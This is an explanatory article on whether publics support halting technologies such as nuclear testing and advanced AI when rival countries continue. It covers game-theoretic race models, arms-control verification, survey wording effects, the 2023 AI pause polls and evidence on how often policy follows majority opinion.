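# Public support for halting a technology when rivals continue

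## What it means to halt a technology while rivals continue

A halt is a temporary pause (a moratorium) or a permanent ban on developing or using a technology. Citizens and governments have sought halts to nuclear weapon tests, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Usually more than one country or company was doing the work, so if one halted, the others might continue. A rival is a country or company that gains if it continues while another halts. Surveys often find majority support for halting a technology, but it is less clear whether most people still support a halt once they learn that rivals will continue, or whether such support leads to binding limits.

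In April 1957, 64 percent of Americans told Gallup that the United States should stop its nuclear tests if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop. In April 1958, Gallup asked only whether the United States should stop, and 28 percent said yes, according to the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik between the two polls, so the change in wording may not explain the whole drop.

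The 1957 question described a joint halt, which the main rivals observe together, by treaty or in parallel. The 1958 question left room for a unilateral halt, in which one side stops while its rivals continue. Support for a halt is conditional if it depends on rivals halting too, and unconditional if it remains when people know that rivals will continue. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in August 1985. In April 1986, 56 percent of Americans wanted the United States to stop testing too if the Soviet suspension continued, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Back Atom Test Ban*. That figure measures conditional support and doesn't show how many of the 56 percent would have wanted the United States to stop alone.

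Answers like these are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked rather than what they show by voting, paying or acting. Researchers can test how firm such a preference is with a trade-off question, which names a drawback of the halt, such as losing a lead, and makes respondents choose. They can also run a split-sample experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different wordings so that researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the wording. Firmness is separate from salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A government may find it easy to ignore a large majority that cares more about something else.

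### From resolutions to treaties

Halts differ greatly in strength. The weakest is a non-binding resolution by a legislature, city council or international assembly that work should stop. A voluntary suspension stops the work, but whoever declared it can end it at will. On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower announced a suspension of American nuclear tests starting October 31, as TIME recounted in *A Test-Ban Primer*. A funding cut ends a project that depends on public money but leaves private and foreign developers free to continue.

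Local rules have legal force within a town, county or state, but a higher level of government can override them through preemption. A national law applies to all developers in the country, but not to those abroad. Only a treaty places duties on rival countries, and only on those that join. Still, a treaty with vague terms and no court to interpret them may be less restrictive than a precise city ordinance.

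A binding limit is a rule with legal force that stops work its developers would otherwise do. A ban on something nobody planned to build is therefore not binding in this sense, even if it has full legal force. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states often comply with treaties because they write ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The paper accepts other scholars' observation that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, but rejects their conclusion that enforcement matters little.

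### A model with two countries

A small model helps separate cases in which a country would halt a technology alone from those in which it would halt only if its rival did too. Two similar countries each choose to continue or halt. A country that continues earns a benefit b, suffers a harm l confined to its own borders, such as accidents at its plants, and causes a harm s to both countries, such as drifting fallout. If both continue, each suffers s twice. If only one continues, it gains an extra a because it has no competitor, while the country that halted loses r through lost markets or military weakness. The model assumes that r is larger than a, meaning that a country loses more by falling behind than it gains by pulling ahead.

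Each country's payoff is then:

- 0 if both halt
- b + a − l − s if it continues alone
- −r − s if it halts alone
- b − l − 2s if both continue

Suppose the rival halts. Continuing pays b + a − l − s and halting pays 0, so halting is better when l + s exceeds b + a. Now suppose the rival continues. Continuing pays b − l − 2s and halting pays −r − s. The rival's share of the harm arrives either way, so one s cancels, and halting is better when l + s exceeds b + r. Since r is larger than a, this is the higher hurdle. Three outcomes follow:

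- If l + s exceeds b + r, a country halts whatever its rival does.
- If l + s lies between b + a and b + r, a country halts only if its rival does. Joint halting and joint continuing are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone.
- If l + s is below b + a, a country continues whatever its rival does. Both would still be better off with a joint halt when l + 2s exceeds b.

With b = 4, a = 1 and r = 6, the hurdles are 5 and 10. The table gives one country's payoffs for three technologies.

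| Harms | Both halt | It continues alone | It halts alone | Both continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 12, s = 0 | 0 | −7 | −6 | −8 | Halt whatever the rival does |
| l = 2, s = 5 | 0 | −2 | −11 | −8 | Halt only if the rival does |
| l = 1, s = 3 | 0 | 1 | −9 | −3 | Continue whatever the rival does |

When all the harm stays at home (l = 12, s = 0), a country loses 6 by halting alone and 8 by continuing alongside its rival. The country is worse off if the rival continues, but halting is still the better choice, so citizens who accept these numbers have good reason to support a halt unconditionally.

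With l = 2 and s = 5, a country that halts alone gets −11, the worst figure in the table, because it loses its position and still suffers the fallout from its rival's technology. Neither country would want to break a joint halt, though, since continuing alone yields −2, which is worse than halting together. Each country therefore needs confidence that the other will halt too.

When l = 1 and s = 3, a country gains by continuing even if it is confident that its rival will halt. Each country gets 0 if both halt and −3 if both continue, but a country that continues while the other halts gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had halted. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking the halt would sustain it, provided someone could detect the breach.

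Pollsters therefore learn little by asking about a joint halt, because a respondent who compares it with a race by both countries should prefer the halt for all three technologies. They can distinguish the technology with purely domestic harm from the other two only by asking about halting alone.

If l + 2s is less than b, neither country would gain from a treaty to halt, because both prefer that both continue. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game whose single rounds have this form. Two players earn 2 each if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing at the end, and if the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, joint safety has the higher expected payoff over the whole game. If one government looks further ahead than another, the two could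 therefore disagree about whether they face a dilemma.

The model leaves out a lot. Both countries know every number in it, whereas real governments argue over whether s is 3 or 30. Each country sees immediately what the other does, so neither cheats. There are only two countries, and with ten, a single holdout might be enough to impose r on the rest.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that each country has a single set of preferences. Voters may give great weight to l because they live near the plant, while their government thinks mainly about r. A majority of voters could then conclude that their country should halt the technology even if rivals continue, while ministers conclude that it should continue whatever rivals do, without either group being confused.

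### Which outcome fits the AI race

Much of the recent modeling concerns AI, and the dispute is largely over which of the three outcomes applies. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this reading, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends a stark version of it. In that paper's model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which ignores the danger of the technology itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on that danger. They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the systems. Rational states would then prefer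 joint restraint and lack only the trust to achieve it. This is the outcome in which a country halts if its rival does.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, reduces the disagreement to one inequality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. In the paper's model, the country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. Accelerating alone is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c, the amount both countries lose if either accelerates. If the gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, joint caution becomes stable, though joint acceleration remains stable too.

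A country gains nothing by holding back alone in either case. This follows from the assumption that both countries suffer the full harm c as soon as one accelerates, so the second country adds no harm by accelerating.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption, which makes a unilateral halt possible. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public backs it. In the paper's model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Loss of control harms both states by an amount C. Its probability is 15 percent if a racing state wins, a figure taken from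 surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins. The odds of winning depend on the gap in capability between the two states and on σ, a measure of uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

For equal rivals, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for C, which measures how bad loss of control is relative to how good a safe win is. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival once C reaches about 1.6, but pauses while its rival races only once C reaches about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the rivals are unequal, there is another possible outcome, called Subversion in the paper, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

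The result depends on several assumptions. In the model, C can exceed the value of winning, which an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow. Pausing is also perfectly safe, yet a state that pauses can still win. It wins about 18 percent of the time against an equal rival that races, and half the time if both pause. A pause in this sense is closer to slow, careful development than to giving up the technology. If neither side gained anything from a joint pause, C would have to reach about 5.7, rather than 1.6, before a state kept to it.

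The two hurdles also depend on other assumptions. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting the risk from racing to 5 percent moves them in opposite directions, to about 2.9 and 5.2, because in this model the risk a racer accepts also determines how much speed it gains.

Roussel and colleagues argue that C, as governments and publics perceive it, is rising. They cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such polls show that people worry, but they can't establish whether that worry amounts to a C of 2 or of 9, which in this model is the difference between conditional and unconditional support. They also acknowledge that they treat each state as one rational actor, when a governing party facing an election may care about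 other things.

### Verification and the secrets it exposes

In all of these models, each side can see what the other has chosen. In practice somebody has to check, and fear of undetected cheating is the usual explanation for why rivals so seldom limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that explanation incomplete. A state that wants to prove its good faith can admit inspectors, who cost almost nothing compared with an arms race, so fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why states refuse them.

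Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control deals can fail because inspectors see too much. A visit that confirms the absence of banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, and the faster and more rewarding cheating would be, the more monitoring it needs. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this limit allows, no agreement with inspections can work. They show that without this conflict, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

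The historical cases fit the argument well. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, chiefly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and inspections of those sites would have helped it do so. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers could verify compliance. They failed to limit armies and air forces because those limits required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military supplies were.

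In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators limited inspectors' access. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

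Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, especially to hawks who reject any agreement they think the enemy could evade. Coe and Vaynman reply that these hawks have a point only because neither side will tolerate inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. They name three things that ease the problem: a trusted third party that reports only on compliance, better remote sensing, and open societies with fewer secrets to lose.

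AI looks like a hard case for arms control on this account. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, places it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike and are used throughout the economy, so a meaningful inspection would expose algorithms, training data and military plans. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, learn little about a country's conventional forces from visiting its power plants.

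*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between an AI leader and a follower six months behind, and finds that a joint pause gets harder to sustain over time. If the leader halts alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because it has less and less left to copy. During a joint pause, computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. By month 24, the follower would need under six months. Shorter warning requires closer monitoring, and in Gan's illustrative scenario the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the additional risk of exposing secrets.

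*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a joint halt, sets up a technical body whose staff face criminal penalties for leaking information. But it also requires that body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, and this removes most of the protection that a discreet third party could offer.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring data centers much as the missile sensor monitored the Soviet plant. They would tap every cable that carries data in or out and record a digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have it checked in a facility built to keep it private. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few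 months. The method would cover data centers that a government has declared, but finding undeclared ones would still require spies and satellites.

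## How surveys measure support for a halt, and how often majorities get their way

Most polls don't ask about halting while a rival continues, though that question would be the most informative in the two-country model. Pollsters commonly use six formats. The invented sample questions below apply each one to a halt on AI.

| Format | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Support/oppose | Do you support or oppose a two-year halt to building more powerful AI? |
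| Forced choice | Which is closer to your view? (a) The country should halt work on more powerful AI until it is safer. (b) The country should continue because the benefits outweigh the risks. |
| Trade-off question | Would you support a two-year halt even if rival countries used the time to take the lead? |
| Split-sample experiment | Half the respondents get the support/oppose question as it stands. The other half get it with the words "while other countries continue" added. |
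| Conjoint experiment | Plan A lasts six months, covers American companies only and trusts them to comply. Plan B lasts two years, covers all major countries and uses inspectors. Which do you prefer? |
| Public consultation survey | You have now read a briefing and arguments for and against a halt. How convincing was each argument? Do you support or oppose the halt? |

A support/oppose question is quick, and pollsters can repeat it for years to follow a trend. But it leaves respondents to imagine the details, so someone who pictures a worldwide treaty and someone who pictures their own country stopping alone may both say yes.

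A forced-choice question presents opposing views equally, which can greatly change the result. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, 55 percent agreed. When Pew asked them to choose between military strength and good diplomacy, only 33 percent chose military strength.

In a trade-off question, the pollster chooses the consequences of the halt. To answer the sample question above, a respondent has to accept that rivals will continue and will gain the lead. Someone who doubts either prediction has no way to say so. Low support may therefore reflect an alarming scenario rather than a weak preference for a halt.

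A split-sample experiment doesn't show which people changed their minds, because nobody answers both versions.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare several pairs of plans whose features a computer has drawn at random. Over thousands of comparisons the other features average out, so researchers can measure how often people choose a plan with a particular feature. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each plan for regulating AI put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally.

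Respondents chose safety-first plans 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first plans, about four times the gap for either of the other features. In China the preference for safety was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference between the two. A joint halt on AI would depend on these two countries more than any others. No plan included a halt or a rival that refused to take part, so the results measure preferences about regulation rather than support for a halt.

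Conjoint results are also easy to misread as showing what a majority wants. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik pointed out in 2022 that the averages mix how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Suppose 40 percent of people insist on a temporary halt whatever else a plan contains. The other 60 percent mildly prefer a permanent one but care more about whether the plan is cheap or expensive. When a temporary plan is paired with a permanent one, the costs are equal half the time, and the 60 percent then choose the permanent plan. When the costs differ, they choose the cheaper plan, which is the temporary one half the time. The temporary plan therefore wins 55 percent of these contests (40 plus a quarter of 60), even though most people prefer a permanent halt.

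Public consultation surveys try to measure what people would think if they knew more, by briefing respondents before asking for their views. These surveys take time to complete. The University of Maryland's *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2019) took its 2,264 registered voters 25 to 30 minutes. The results may reflect considered judgment better than those of an ordinary poll, but they may predict the next election less well, since most voters will never read the briefing.

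### What distorts the answers

Some people agree with almost any statement put to them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few surveys that can help estimate how much this affects measured support for a halt. The survey, of 1,099 American adults in mid-2023, included both "I support" and "I oppose" versions of a statement about government regulation that slows AI development. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), average agreement was 4.90 with the "support" version and 3.40 with the "oppose" version.

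If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8, so the second would have been 3.10. If a habit of agreeing raised both averages equally, it added 0.15 to each. Subtracting that leaves support at 4.75, still above the scale's midpoint of 4. Bullock and colleagues also asked about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average agreement with these bans ranged from 4.64 to 4.82, but they asked no reversed versions of these questions, so the same correction isn't possible.

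Other respondents make up an opinion on the spot. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Some people probably also make up opinions about unfamiliar proposals to halt a technology, particularly if the pollster doesn't offer "don't know" as a choice.

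The verb in a survey question also affects the answers. In 1940 the pollster Donald Rugg found that 62 percent of Americans would not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent would forbid them, even though the two policies are the same. A pollster who asks whether to "ban" a technology may therefore find less support for a halt than one who asks whether to "allow" it.

The way a survey describes the technology also seems to affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves and found that 9 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Three months later, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent did. Elsey and Moss, who reported the second survey in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), suggest that Monmouth's description may have brought frightening machines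 to mind. But the two surveys also used different answer scales and samples, and Elsey and Moss could not identify the cause of the gap.

Sponsors have a say in these choices and in which results they publish. In a list of 2023 polls on pausing AI, AI Impacts warns that the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned one of them, is an advocacy group that favors caution, and that several other sponsors may have agendas. Yet the institute's question about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research drew 49 percent support and 25 percent opposition, which was less support than most of the other polls found. Some people may like the idea of a pause but dislike enforcing it by law. That would matter a lot for binding limits, but nobody tested it by randomly assigning respondents to wordings with and without legal enforcement.

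Finally, respondents don't have to act on their answers. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias and usually measure it in money. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) reviewed 29 experiments that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they or others actually paid, and found that people overstated the amount by a factor of about three on average. A few extreme results pull that average up, and a later review by James Murphy and colleagues put the median overstatement at 35 percent. Neither figure converts into percentage points of support for a law. But the concern applies directly to trade-off questions, because respondents can say they would accept higher prices or a lost lead without having to accept either.

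### The 2023 question on pausing AI

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Within a month, pollsters had asked five groups of Americans about a pause, using four different wordings.

| Survey in April 2023 | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2023), April 3 | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 69% | 13% | 84% |
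| YouGov, April 7–11 | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | The same, plus critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities | Some technology leaders want a pause, others disagree | 51% | 25% | 67% |

The three middle rows come from a split-sample experiment. After critics complained that its first poll had named only one side's supporters, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to three wordings. Support ranged from 57 percent (58 in Rethink Priorities' account) to 61 percent, and YouGov concluded that wording had little effect among the versions it tried. That conclusion is reasonable for large effects, but with about 333 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

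The difference was bigger between two polls with identical wording. Support for the version that named only the pause's supporters was 69 percent on April 3 and 61 percent a week later. The first poll came sooner after the letter and included non-citizens. Before the pause question, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence in the first poll and about the end of humanity in the second. Any of these differences might have contributed, but if thinking about extinction makes people favor a pause, the second figure should have been higher.

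Rethink Priorities wanted a more neutral question, so it referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and included the view of others who disagreed. It surveyed 2,444 adults from an online panel, used a statistical model to estimate opinion among each type of person, and weighted the types to match the national population. It estimated that 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know.

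The neutral answer doesn't account for the whole drop. Among people who took a side, support was 67 percent, compared with 72 to 76 percent in YouGov's experiment. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more balanced wording may explain the difference, but it also used a different panel and a different weighting method. Such differences can matter a lot even when the wording is similar. Rethink Priorities and Monmouth both asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55 percent in favor, and Rethink Priorities later estimated 70 percent.

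In all five groups, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. But the two YouGov wordings that mentioned the letter described its proposal as a "world-wide" pause, which is close to a joint halt. YouGov's shortest version didn't specify who would pause, and none of its versions mentioned a rival that would continue. The YouGov results therefore provide little evidence about unconditional support, and only later polls mentioned China.

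### When 64 percent becomes 40 percent

Pollsters could test how mentioning rivals affects support for a halt. In an invented example, a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups and asks whether they support a halt to some technology, telling only the second group that rivals will continue. Support is 64 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second. The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the added information clearly reduced support.

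If news that rivals are continuing never makes anyone more supportive, then 40 percent of people support the halt unconditionally, 24 percent support it conditionally and 36 percent oppose it. But the news might increase support among some people, such as those who want their country to set an example or who take the rivals' work as a sign of how dangerous the technology has become.

Without that assumption, the share of people who support the halt under both wordings could be anywhere from 4 percent, because 64 and 40 add up to 104, to 40 percent. The share who support the halt only until they hear about rivals could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 60 percent. The upper end is hardly plausible, but the pollster can't rule it out when each person answers only one of the questions. The pollster could ask everyone both questions to see who changes sides, though some people would then stick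 to their first answer to appear consistent.

The first question, which found 64 percent support, also leaves unclear what respondents assumed rivals would do. Some may have said no because they assumed that rivals would continue. Suppose that the pollster tells a third group that rivals will halt too, and 72 percent support a halt. Conditional support is then 32 points (72 minus 40), again assuming that nobody supports a halt only if rivals continue. The two-group experiment underestimated it by 8 points, at 24 (64 minus 40), because its first question did not specify that rivals would also halt.

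Some people who don't support halting alone may be unsure rather than opposed. If 40 percent support it, 35 percent oppose it, and 25 percent are unsure, supporters outnumber opponents but are not a majority. A newspaper could accurately report this result as "most people don't support halting alone" or as "more people support halting alone than oppose it."

### Surveys against real votes

Switzerland is an unusually good place to test whether survey answers match what people do, because its citizens vote on so many specific questions. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used votes on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided these applications by secret ballot, after voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education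 and other characteristics. In 2014, the researchers showed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities profiles of invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics, and compared each characteristic's effect in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

The best format was a conjoint experiment that showed two applicants side by side and let respondents accept or reject each one. Its estimates differed from the effects in the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most. In those votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey reproduced this gap almost exactly, even though respondents had reason to hide a preference based on origin.

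But the same format badly underestimated the overall rejection rate. It predicted that voters would turn down 21 percent of the actual applicants, but they had turned down 37 percent. This may be partly because 56 percent of respondents accepted every applicant they saw. In the format closest to the real leaflets, where respondents read a single short description at a time, 72 percent accepted every applicant, and the penalty for origin almost disappeared.

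If this carries over to technology, the 24-point drop in the invented example deserves more trust than the 64 or the 40. The drop might even be too small, since people who agree to everything will also agree to a halt when rivals continue. But citizenship votes are very different from arms races. Swiss voters were familiar with the kind of decision they were making, while few people have ever had to choose whether their country should give up a technology alone. The choice of respondents also matters. A separate experiment with university students and staff missed some of the real effects by as much as 28 points.

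Funk (2013), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, tested how accurately surveys measure levels of support. She compared the results of 184 Swiss national votes between 1987 and 2007 with telephone surveys of about 1,000 people conducted two or three weeks after each vote. Interviewers asked how people had voted, so changes of mind and late campaigning should not explain any differences. The average gap was 4.7 percentage points, and about half the gaps were statistically significant. In the vote with the largest gap, 72 percent of surveyed voters said they had backed better conditions for working mothers, but the actual share was 55 percent.

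Four of the votes were on proposals against nuclear power, including two for ten-year halts to building new plants. The surveys overstated support for these by an average of 5.2 points. The average fell to 1.8 points when Funk adjusted the samples to match the parties' election results, which suggests that the surveys reached too many left-wing voters. She cautions that this may overcorrect, because some right-wing voters may be unwilling to name their party. People also tended to side with the winner after the vote, and surveys overstated support by about 5 points more for proposals that passed than for those that failed.

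A 5-point error would put a 53 percent majority for a halt in doubt, but not a 64 percent majority. Five points is probably too small an allowance for an ordinary poll, though, because Funk's respondents had already been through a campaign.

California's Proposition 37 shows how a campaign can erode majority support. The 2012 ballot measure would have required labels on many foods made with genetically engineered ingredients. Although it proposed labeling rather than a halt, it began with majority support, as proposed halts often do. In September, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Opponents, mostly seed and food companies, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and warned of higher grocery bills, lawsuits and arbitrary exemptions. By late October, the same pollsters found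 44 percent in favor and 42 percent against, and in November the measure lost with 48.6 percent of the vote.

The September poll may well have measured opinion accurately at the time. Voters had considered an appealing idea without its drawbacks, and the opponents' advertising then presented it as a trade-off. Nobody can say how much of the drop the advertising caused, because there was no comparable electorate that hadn't been exposed to it. The late poll came close to the result, which suggests that the earlier poll differed from it more because people had not yet thought their answers through than because they answered dishonestly. Supporters of a halt that threatens a large industry can expect a similar campaign against it.

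### How often policy follows majorities

Most countries rarely hold referendums, so a majority that wants a halt usually has to persuade legislators. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) compared state law with majority opinion on 39 policies in the American states, on subjects from abortion to education. It estimated opinion in each state with the same kind of model that Rethink Priorities used, and found that the law matched the majority view only about half the time.

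Legislators did not necessarily ignore opinion, since Lax and Phillips found that the more people in a state supported a policy, the more likely the state was to have it. But the support needed to make a state likely to act can be well above 50 percent, or well below it if legislators already favor the policy. Rising support for a halt can therefore improve its chances even if a bare majority isn't enough.

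In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on proposed policy changes and checked whether the federal government made each change within four years. It made about 30 percent of the changes that a narrow majority favored and about 43 percent of those that 80 percent favored.

Gilens and Page also tried to separate the influence of middle-income Americans, Americans near the top of the income scale and organized interest groups. After accounting for the other two, they found almost no effect of middle-income Americans' opinions. Several political scientists have disputed this result. Middle- and high-income Americans usually want the same things, so there is little evidence about whose wishes affect policy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the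 two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The high-income side got its way on 53 percent of those and the middle-income side on 47 percent. Omar Bashir's (2015) simulations indicated that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens and Page regard the frequent agreement between income groups as luck for ordinary citizens, who get what they want when richer people want it too.

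On AI, Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than other people did, but the two groups' preferences were broadly similar.

Even large majorities for change usually fail to get it. Critics mostly do not dispute this finding, which is the more important one for halts. A halt to work already under way is a change, and its opponents need only block a bill. But if the technology depends on public money or an official permit, its developers need a decision in their favor, and a majority against them can win if legislators do nothing.

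Salience also matters. Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that received more attention. In his work on nuclear arms control, Thomas Graham also stresses the size of the majority. In April 2023 the pause on AI had majority support but little salience. Elsey and Moss estimated that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4 percent picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. Support for a pause did not differ by party, which may mean that few politicians had yet taken a side.

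When the public cares more about an issue, a majority could have more influence but also be harder to measure. In the Swiss surveys, Funk found that respondents overstated their support for left-backed proposals mainly when the public considered the vote important. The overstatement was about twice as large in votes with heavy newspaper advertising as in other votes.

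## Experiments that tell people others will not stop

Researchers have tested how people react when told that other countries won't hold back, in both climate and weapons policy. On climate, they asked whether a country should cut emissions even if others don't. Cutting emissions limits the use of a technology rather than halting it, but people face the same choice between acting and waiting for others. On weapons, they asked whether a country should build autonomous weapons if others are building them. After hearing that others won't hold back, most people still support cutting emissions, but many no longer oppose building autonomous weapons.

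### Cutting emissions while others pollute

In their research review *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy* (2017), McGrath and Bernauer explain that the 2015 Paris Agreement largely gave up on setting emission targets centrally and relies on policies that each country adopts voluntarily. The agreement therefore needs citizens to accept cuts without a guarantee that other countries will match them.

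Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer (2015) surveyed about 1,200 people each in the United States and India. Most respondents didn't care whether a climate policy depended on what other countries did. The researchers also gave some respondents a reason to doubt that acting alone would work. The Americans among them read that, according to many experts, their country produces only a fifth of carbon emissions and can't solve the problem by itself. Support for unilateral action fell from 72 to 60 percent in the United States and from 60 to 58 percent in India, according to Takemura's *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action*.

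A majority in both countries remained in favor. But the Americans read that their sacrifice might achieve little, which is a milder warning than being told a rival would profit from it. Policymakers mostly fear that rivals will profit, because factories may lose business to competitors in countries with looser rules. Steffen Kallbekken, a climate policy researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Takemura that he would have liked it to explore industry's support as well as the public's, since both determine what is politically feasible.

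Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, used data from 26 countries to separate people who would match others' efforts from people who would ignore them. One of their sources was a World Bank poll from before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. Pollsters asked each person what their country should do if the other countries reached an agreement and what it should do if they didn't. The table shows the percentages for four large emitters and the average for all 16 countries polled.

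| Country | Act whatever others do | Don't act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Act only if others don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 96 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| India | 83 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Russia | 67 | 13 | 19 | 2 |
| United States | 73 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Average of 16 countries | 86 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

These figures probably overstate the public's willingness to act when others don't. The poll asked whether a country "would have a responsibility" to act if the others failed to agree, which is easy to say yes to. A 2009 survey by the German Marshall Fund offered people in the United States and 12 European countries a more balanced choice. They could say that their side should do as much as it can even if others do less, or only as much as others do. On average, 79 percent chose the first answer. But the survey had no answer for people who wanted to do nothing, and people who think a country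 can't do much could still say that it should do all it can.

Tingley and Tomz checked whether respondents had overlooked the cost of action. In the World Bank poll, 60 percent expected that action would require higher energy prices. In every country, these people supported unconditional action at least as strongly as those who expected no increase. Ignorance of the cost is therefore unlikely to explain the support, though support might fall once people had to pay the higher prices.

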